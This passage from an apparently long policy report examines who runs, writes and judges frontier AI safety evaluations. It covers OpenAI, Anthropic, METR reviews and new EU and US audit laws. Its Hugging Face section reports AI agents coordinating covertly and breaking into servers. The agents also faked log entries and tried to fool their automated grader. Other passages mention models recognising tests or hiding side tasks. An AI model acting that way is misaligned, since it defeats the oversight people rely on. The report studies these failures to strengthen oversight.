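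The committee could recover them only by asking the executives whose decision it is reviewing. A trial committee gets its closed report from the reporting statistician and can discuss it without anyone from the sponsor present. The framework neither provides for nor rules out a meeting between the board committee and the people who ran the tests.

There is some evidence that the committee's members don't simply accept the first briefing. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony that Kolter gave in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He said that besides two formal requests to delay a model, there were many other times when the committee "inquired about information or asked for more data prior to final review". Kolter was under oath and was the person best placed to know, though he was describing his own committee's diligence. It isn't clear from this testimony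 whether the extra data came from the logs or from another summary.

### The team that used to write the reports

In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made the same team, Preparedness, responsible for conducting evaluations, monitoring and forecasting risks, and summarising the work in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The reports were to include recommendations on what OpenAI needed to change to plan ahead. The entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, dates the framework to December 18, 2023, and lists the creation of both the team and the advisory group among its main provisions.

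That arrangement separated judging from the other roles and gave much of the rest to one team. A trial would divide the work differently. The statistical centre at Wisconsin, for example, gave committees analyses and left the conclusions to them. But the 2023 text identified the team that the advisory group and everyone else at OpenAI should question about a number. When OpenAI revised the policy in April 2025, its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates and governs. The revised text is clearer about the advisory group's options and the leadership's powers, but it doesn't say which team writes the Capabilities Report.

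In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. After TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

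Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate subjects, and TNW notes that this part isn't in dispute. They disagree about whether what remains is still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. For tracing the advisory group's evidence, who now compiles the Capabilities Report matters more than what the arrangement is called, but neither account includes that information. Each subject could have its own report, or Jain's staff could assemble a single report from three.

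TNW raised the concern that no single team would have the whole picture any more. For example, the cybersecurity staff could count crashed runs as failures while the biology staff leave them out, and the advisory group would compare the two scores without knowing that they follow different rules. A central team would have a better chance of noticing the difference. TNW also gives the argument for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers understand the systems they assess. Joe Constantino made a similar point in 2001 when he defended trial statisticians who work with the data every day.

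Who the specialists report to seems to matter more than how many teams they form. TNW originally reported that responsibility sat within the teams shipping the product. If so, the person who decides whether a crash counts could have a manager with a release date to meet. In a later statement, OpenAI put the subject leaders under the head of safety, which is better for independent testing. It didn't say in the statement who Jain reports to. TNW also reports that OpenAI had moved its safety work back into research in July, and that the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left then.

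Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to treat a model as having reached a critical threshold, and the leadership makes the final decision. TNW's article therefore overstates the Preparedness team's role when it says the team "owned" that decision under the old structure. If the team had a decisive influence, it came from choosing and describing the evidence.

### A second report, for legal purposes

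In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. This policy didn't replace the earlier Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

The new policy applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework deals with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also adds risk areas, including harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing beforehand, so a review body would have less evaluation evidence to read before release.

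The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, and again OpenAI doesn't say who writes it. This report seems to have a different purpose from the Capabilities Report. OpenAI says the report will document why the company considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group and of outside experts where available. Because it draws on the group's recommendations, it comes too late to be the evidence the group judged and is closer to a record of a decision. Someone who read only the Model Report would see the evidence after the company had decided how to interpret it.

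OpenAI also commits to writing down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This could help a reader who has no access to the logs. For example, if the hacking report included the condition that its conclusion fails when two or more of the ten exploits reflect real skill, an outsider would know which runs to ask about.

Under the same policy, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the company's most advanced models in the EU, also oversees those models' risks for European purposes. OpenAI commits to presenting important changes to the policy to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee, but the policy doesn't specify what evaluation evidence the Irish directors receive. They may get full reports under internal rules, but a reader of the policy can't tell whether they could question a test result or only note that a process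 exists.

OpenAI writes in the May policy that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. A reviewer who applied that standard to the invented hacking test would treat the model as High at 33.3%, since the uncertainty extends well past 35%. The choice of denominator would then matter less, because most of the defensible figures lead to the same decision. But the reviewer could apply the standard only if the report gave the uncertainty as well as saying that the result was below the threshold.

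### Safety cases and records that nobody can edit

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and that much of the text dated from 2023. The 2025 version had said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rewrite, it had found that its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, so the update was late by its own plan.

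On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines that may form part of the old procedure's replacement. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, but not the use or release of models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" while it works on a framework for them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledged that making its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

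If AI developers moved from test reports to safety cases, the judges would read a document whose writer has to argue that it is safe to proceed. A trial's reporting statistician doesn't have to argue for a conclusion. It would therefore be more important to know who wrote the document and whether anyone is assigned to argue the other side.

A safety case also makes assumptions easier to spot than a plain score does. A safety case for the invented model would have to state that the ten crashes had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, and a reviewer could then ask for evidence. A report that gives only 33.3% relies on the same assumption, but a reviewer could easily miss it.

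The September guidelines also recommend storing transcripts of agents' work where nobody can change them, for example in write-once storage. This would help with one of the problems in the previous section, because a company couldn't make the record look better after an incident, and staff couldn't damage it by accident. It wouldn't help with activity that the system never recorded, or with the faked entries that METR found in logs from the Hugging Face attack, which write-once storage would preserve. A permanent record also helps a review body only if it can open the record or send someone to do so.

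According to The Indian Express, OpenAI advises against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the automated graders that score the model during training. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less trustworthy for people who later check it for signs of cheating.

I have found no sign of a finished framework in the company's announcements from the following weeks.

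None of the posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026, on OpenAI's *Safety* news page announces a new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had already introduced safety cases. It also set out three stages: research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Under the 2025 framework, the main review came before release, so the new process should give the judges more chances to stop a model early.

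OpenAI's wording on who reviews what is looser than before. In 2025, it was that the advisory group "reviews the Capabilities Report". In the November post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. Perhaps only the harder cases now go to the group, which would be reasonable if the number of reviews has grown a lot. Or the post may be a loose summary of a stricter internal rule. If some reviews do stop at a lower level, it matters more who conducts them and whether those people also ran the tests.

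Some of the evidence in these reviews now comes from AI models. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed systems in which it trains new ones. These teams can try far more routes than human testers could. If they fail, the system may be secure, but the models may also have had poor tools or instructions, or not really tried. A review body that read only "no escapes" couldn't tell which explanation was right, just as it couldn't tell a weak model from poor elicitation.

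Outsiders have begun to see more of the record. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, these organisations may receive evaluation data and talk to the researchers responsible.

### Who does what at OpenAI

The table shows the route at each date. "Not stated" means that the policy or statement doesn't address the point, though OpenAI may well have an internal rule. "Not established" means that the public evidence described above doesn't settle the point.

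| Date and source | Who tests | Who writes | Who judges | Is log access stated? | To whom do the testers report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, first Preparedness Framework | Preparedness team | Preparedness team | Safety Advisory Group receives the reports | Not established | Findings go to the advisory group; line of management not established |
| April 2025, revised Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, with outside evaluators in some deeper tests | Not stated | Advisory group recommends, chief executive or designee decides, board can reverse | Not stated; the group may review "all other relevant materials" | Not stated |
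| May 2026, Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI, sometimes with outside evaluators | Not stated | Advisory group recommends; board of OpenAI Ireland oversees for EU purposes | Not stated | Not stated |
| August 2026, OpenAI's statement to TNW | Leaders for three subjects are responsible; who runs each test is not stated | Not stated | Not covered | Not covered | Subject leaders report to Saachi Jain, head of safety |
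| November 2026, post on managing risk | OpenAI, partly using its own models | Not established | Advisory group may review; board committee oversees | Not established | Not established |

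## Has the route of the evidence ever changed a judgement about an AI model?

There is no public case of a developer releasing or withholding a model because someone outside the company wrote the evaluation report. But people judging AI models have received wrong or incomplete information several times. In the most serious example, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 although the leaders handling a security problem didn't know what another team had seen in May.

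### What OpenAI's board heard about GPT-4

In winter 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account in its summary of an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*.

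This could happen without anyone altering an evaluation report, because the board relied on Altman to pass on the committee's decisions. The episode was one of several that led the board to distrust Altman, whom it fired in November 2023. It therefore affected a judgement about him, but it affected one about GPT-4 only if OpenAI went ahead with the other two enhancements on the basis of an approval they didn't have.

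In May 2024 Toner made a broader complaint. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* quotes her as saying that Altman repeatedly gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. As a result, she said, the board couldn't know how well those processes worked.

OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. It pointed to an independent review that had concluded the board didn't fire Altman over product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The law firm WilmerHale led the review, held dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. The directors who oversaw it have said they don't accept Toner's claims about events at OpenAI.

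The review is good evidence about why the board acted, but it doesn't show whether Altman described the approvals correctly. His statements to the board aren't among the things it ruled out. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks both that Altman misled people and that the story of a firing over AI safety was false.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated Altman for *The New Yorker*. They interviewed Altman and more than a hundred people closely connected to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Tech Brew reports that they also had memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI before the winter of 2022, so his notes can't confirm what the board heard about GPT-4. The joint committee's record of its approvals could settle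 the matter.

### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. This was how it decided whether the model had reached Anthropic's capability threshold for automating AI research. Most of the company's tests of how well the model works alone were no longer useful for judging this, because the model scored close to the maximum. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

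The result changed as it moved between documents. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing.)

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 unlikely within three months, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| System card | Five people first gave one of the higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them |
| Sabotage risk report | 0 of 16 believed the model could do this |
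| February 2026 risk report | None of the participants believed the model met the threshold |
| Wording METR proposed | 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and 1 never answered directly |

After contacting the five, Anthropic concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, but it also said that all five had changed their answers. METR learned that this was wrong while preparing a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic then disclosed that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short, and that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the "none of the participants"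 wording inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR presumably repeated the error in March because it was working from Anthropic's summary of the follow-up. An outside reader who gets the same summary as the insiders can easily make the same mistake.

The survey's design also limited the conclusions it could support. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 15 privately put the chance at 45% or at zero. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the most important question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could nudge people towards lower answers.

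Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, this method can bias the count, because nobody would have gone back to any of the other 11 who had misread the question and given too low an answer.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The evidence from public use did not yet exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

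METR learned about the five initial answers from Anthropic's own system card and about the unanswered question from Anthropic's staff, which counts in the company's favour. The information was lost when somebody condensed the survey into one sentence, as could easily happen to a writer who did not mean to mislead.

For later surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking other measures over time, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power. The automation index that Anthropic published in September 2026 could have the grading bias that Dubois and colleagues described, because Anthropic's own models did the rating. Outsiders could test for this by rating a sample of the same work.

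### What METR asked Anthropic for

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk in October 2025. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report and shared drafts with and without its redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which METR judged whether the evidence supported the report.

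METR began reviewing the Opus 4.6 report on February 11, 2026. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of its own internal review. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. It agreed that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to what the public knew about the risk, although it thought one passage contained some information Anthropic could have released.

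Some of the answers revealed problems that a reader of the report couldn't have found. Anthropic had used a model to scan its training environments for rewards that might encourage power-seeking. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that people had then done a basic check of those. METR downgraded its objection.

Anthropic also told METR about flaws in its own experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Because of the flaws, Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. The flaws are hard to explain as a company flattering its product, because they made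 the model look more dangerous.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on March 3. METR then dropped two objections it had rated significant and six it had rated minor. One significant objection was that Anthropic had assumed in its central argument that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, when they might also come from earlier training. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

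METR still had two large disagreements with Anthropic. It thought the model could probably recognise many of Anthropic's behavioural tests as artificial, which makes good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also thought the report gave little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone, since that part relied on the staff survey. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, but it accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

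The exchange improved a document, but it couldn't have changed the decision to release the model, because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR finished. METR said it would have been less confident without those weeks of public use. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. METR reports that it rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information, and it wants future agreements to allow the company only to make redactions. Anthropic didn't use the veto in either Opus 4.6 review, but an evaluator who knows about a veto may write more cautiously.

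### What the Hugging Face investigators could read

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company investigated its own records and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI also invited investigators from METR and Redwood, who looked separately at how the agents had behaved.

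They began with about 80 logs that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 logs and the board's full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

On August 3 the investigators described the wider data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to continue without it if they could state the limits clearly. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take substantial extra time. During their second visit, the investigators estimated that their roughly 285 logs contained a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the calculation, got about 30%, and invited them back to read nearly 1,200 logs, some of which they already had.

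OpenAI had chosen the earlier set of logs by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. That is a sensible way to find the most alarming logs, but it may miss agents that spent their time on something else. The larger set came from a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators discovered the faked log entries and worked out how the group's larger projects had developed only after they had this larger set. METR published the history of these visits with the findings, so readers can see how much the conclusions depended on who chose the logs.

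To check that the larger set was nearly complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and believed they had found which agent wrote each of another six. The Wisconsin centre similarly checked trial databases against separate enrolment records. A review body could ask for the same check on any evaluation logs that can be compared with an independent record.

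OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It set the period the investigators could cover, agreed with them on seven questions (one of which it had asked to add) and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes a redaction. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the logs. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

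The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, or its plans for fixing them. After the incident, according to The Decoder, METR argued that a full investigation should try to trace the misbehaviour to specific training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, compared with the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI.

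### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts differ most clearly on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary cause. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the required answers, and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automated grader that they wrongly expected to check their logs.

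The investigators had Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labelled the main motive as understanding or reaching the grader for around 60, and as finding solutions or other agents' logs for roughly 30. The investigators hadn't checked these labels in detail and thought the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI also wrote that many agents continued the attack days after finding the right answer because of what they believed about the grader. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, but the emphasis affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would not remove the motive to understand or reach the grader.

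The accounts also give different impressions of how many agents objected. OpenAI wrote that some agents "walked away" and quoted two of them. METR and Redwood described one agent that refused to take part at all, and found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew quickly joined in. Someone who read only OpenAI's post could easily overestimate how much the agents' ethical doubts restrained them.

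Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI hadn't published the specific prompt it gave the agents. METR and Redwood described some of the instructions, which told each agent to use only one intended security flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. They also changed the public understanding of the attack's size. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* contrasts their figure of roughly 700 agents with an earlier belief that one or two were responsible.

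OpenAI had already paused some of its training when both reports came out on August 26, so the published findings can't have caused the pause. OpenAI says the outside work informed its own analysis, and earlier drafts may have had some influence.

### A warning that did not reach the right people

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it shouldn't have had. On July 4, heavy activity by agents brought down the internal system that hosted the board. OpenAI's security team closed one of the holes the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the board. The company then restarted its hacking tests. By July 8 agents had set up a new board, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

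According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling the July problem didn't know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. They were responding to an outage and a security hole, when the larger problem was that agents meant to work alone were cooperating. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to showing that a gap in the evidence affected a safety decision. If the leaders had known, they might have kept the tests off until someone found a way to stop the agents communicating, or they might still have decided that rebuilding the system was enough.

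OpenAI published two versions of its admission on the same day. In the technical report, as Forlini quotes it, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post summarising that report, it wrote that they "should have", accepting that it ought to have responded earlier.

The May team had information that another part of the company needed, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team had slanted or hidden anything. A firewall between the people who run tests and the people who judge them could make it more likely that such information doesn't reach those who need it. OpenAI responded by setting clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also extended automatic monitoring to more of its tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the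 security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Outside testers found two other incidents before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that AISI and Irregular, a security testing company, had each told it about OpenAI models going beyond the limits of a test. AISI found 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In Irregular's test, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Both testers contributed to the problem, AISI by not telling the agents how they could use the internet and Irregular by connecting its test to the internet by mistake. Outside testers can give a developer evidence that it lacks, but their tests need checking too.

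### When a developer finds against its own model

OpenAI has also reached conclusions that were bad for its own business. In its August post, it said its Astra-class models might have Critical cyber capabilities and that it would monitor their reasoning whenever they used tools. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and described the cost and delay to its research as significant. OpenAI later classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

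These decisions are strong evidence that a company's own process does not always find its models safe enough. A Critical rating brings extra requirements, so OpenAI had a reason to avoid one. It still reached that finding without an outside author writing the report.

The process may have worked in this case for other reasons. OpenAI was under close public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and understating the next model's abilities would have been risky for the company. The evidence may also have been too strong to miss. When a model breaks into well-protected systems in test after test, counting ten crashed runs as failures makes little difference. Who writes the report should matter more when a model scores close to the threshold, as in the invented hacking test. Adverse findings on very capable models can't show how a company handles such close scores.

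### Would a different author have helped?

An outside author with the 16 original answers and no stake in the release would most likely have reported the Opus 4.6 survey differently, having little reason to reduce the answers to "none". But Anthropic could have prevented much of the problem by settling the wording beforehand, following up with everyone and publishing the first answers next to the final ones. An outside author who received only the company's summary would have done no better than METR did in March.

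For the GPT-4 approvals, the board needed to communicate directly with the joint committee. The Hugging Face investigators gained most from being able to request more logs and check whether the set was complete. Without those powers, an independent author would have written a fair report that covered only 30% of the activity.

Lack of time could explain several of the errors just as well as a conflict of interest. The METR and Redwood investigators had no product to sell, but for a while they missed some of their analysis agents' mistakes because they had too much to read. Anthropic's survey question was vague enough that five people may really have misunderstood it. Moving the work to an outside organisation with the same deadline and question would fix neither problem.

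The cases also aren't a fair sample. The public knows about them because a board member spoke out, or because a company let outsiders in and allowed them to publish. A company that would fare badly in such a review has less reason to agree to one, so misleading reports could be more common than these cases suggest. They could also be less common, because the press has little reason to cover a board briefing that was accurate.

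## What do laws and public commitments require?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The EU's code of practice calls for outsiders to test the most advanced models. But none of the main laws or pledges in the EU and the United States requires an outsider to write the report that the people judging the results read, as became common in drug company trials. The outsiders with the closest access to developers' logs are working under voluntary agreements, and the developers set most of the terms.

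### Checking the procedure or redoing the analysis

A procedural audit checks whether a developer followed its rules. A reanalysis goes back to the logs and works out the result again.

Suppose the developer in the invented hacking test reports a success rate of 33.3%, just under its threshold of 35%. A procedural auditor asks for proof that the developer set the threshold in advance, ran the test before release and sent the report to its review body. The developer did all of this, so it passes. Someone who reanalyses the logs finds that counting the 20 disputed runs differently would put the model over the threshold. The procedural auditor misses this because the developer hasn't broken a rule.

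A reanalysis can miss problems too. If the company's leaders released the model before the review body had read the report, the logs wouldn't show it, but a procedural auditor who compared the dates would notice.

The two kinds of check overlap when the rules are precise. If the developer's policy required the writer to leave out crashed runs and count exploits as failures, the auditor would have to read the logs to check compliance. If the developer had committed only to "rigorous" testing, the auditor would have little to check. The value of a procedural audit therefore depends on wording the developer chose, and a developer that expects an audit has a reason to keep it vague.

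Neither check can reliably detect weak elicitation, which takes new runs of the model.

### New tests under the EU code

Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*, its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

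According to the summary of the chapter's appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators should get enough access to do the job, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. With that version, they would be less likely to mistake the model's refusals for a lack of ability.

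A company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified ones and failed, which could happen quite often, since only a handful of small organisations do this work. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, this judgement depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. But a poor scaffold can lower a model's score, so a company that tested a more capable model badly could conclude that it was similar to its predecessor. The company would then be exempt from the outside evaluation that might have found the mistake.

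The company still writes the main document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Under the code, it gives this report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code also asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk and for assurance, which means checking that the company's way of managing the risk works. Senior managers should oversee the risk where appropriate. A company could presumably meet these conditions and still let the team that ran the tests write the Model Report.

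The chapter also provides for the Model Report to include random samples of test inputs and outputs. If the writer chose the examples, they could leave out the awkward ones. In the invented test, five logs drawn at random would include at least one of the 20 disputed runs about 68% of the time. Seeing a disputed run might prompt the AI Office to ask how the company had counted such runs, though five logs would not be enough to correct the score.

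Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on the company's documents. It can do this, for example, when the information it has isn't enough to judge whether the company complies. It can also request access to the model, including the source code. But the Commission has to decide to use this power, so many models may never be evaluated this way.

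In its May 2026 policy, which is also the public summary of its framework under the code, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, possibly including independent evaluators. That is weaker than the code's requirement. The full framework may be stricter, but someone who read only the summary couldn't tell that the code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions.

### Illinois's annual audit

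Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. They apply to developers that took in more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations.

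The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. But the developer still hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The doubts that the FDA's Robert Temple raised about statistical centres in 2001 therefore apply here too.

The audit is procedural and covers the developer's compliance with its own safety framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. An auditor could still learn a lot, because the law has provisions on access and record-keeping (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). But an auditor who read the logs and disagreed with the 33.3% figure would have to identify which part of the framework the developer had violated.

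A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

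The developer writes its own account of the risks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

### California and New York

Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI says the Model Report it writes for the EU also serves as the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

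California added a voluntary system in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to set up the application process and the criteria. The text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, specifically says that no developer has to hire one. (GovBuddy's own summary describes a new state commission, but the law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.)

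The law is fairly precise about independence. An organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The organisation can't depend on the company for its operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. Before designating a firm, the agency would have to consider conflicts like the one in the HA-1A trial, where the contractor's president chaired the monitoring committee.

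The law is much weaker on access, because it gives the organisations no right to see a developer's records. They would have to negotiate for them in each contract. The law defines an AI audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, which is again a procedural audit. A verification organisation could also offer to reanalyse test results, since it must know how to assess a model's risks, but no developer has to accept.

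A developer might hire an auditor anyway to protect itself in court. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, evidence that the auditor followed a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. A developer with this motive may not want a very thorough audit.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Customers will be able to see which auditors claim to meet the standards, but registration doesn't give auditors access to a developer's logs.

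### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

A company could keep this promise by hiring an auditor to check its paperwork or by letting an evaluator reanalyse its tests. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled how the outsiders would be paid, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

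The table compares the instruments. "Not established" means that the public descriptions discussed above don't settle the point.

| Instrument | Must testers or auditors be independent? | Can outsiders see the records? | Who writes the report? | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Evaluators get access to the model; the AI Office gets samples | The company | New tests |
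| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The auditor gets access under the law; its extent is not established | The company writes the risk report, the auditor the audit report | Procedural audit |
| California SB 813 | Yes, but hiring one is voluntary | No right of access | The auditor, if the company hires one | Mainly procedural audit |
| California AB 1405 | Standards for registered auditors | Not established | Not established | Register of auditors |
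| California SB 53 | No annual audit | No access through an audit | The company | Publication |
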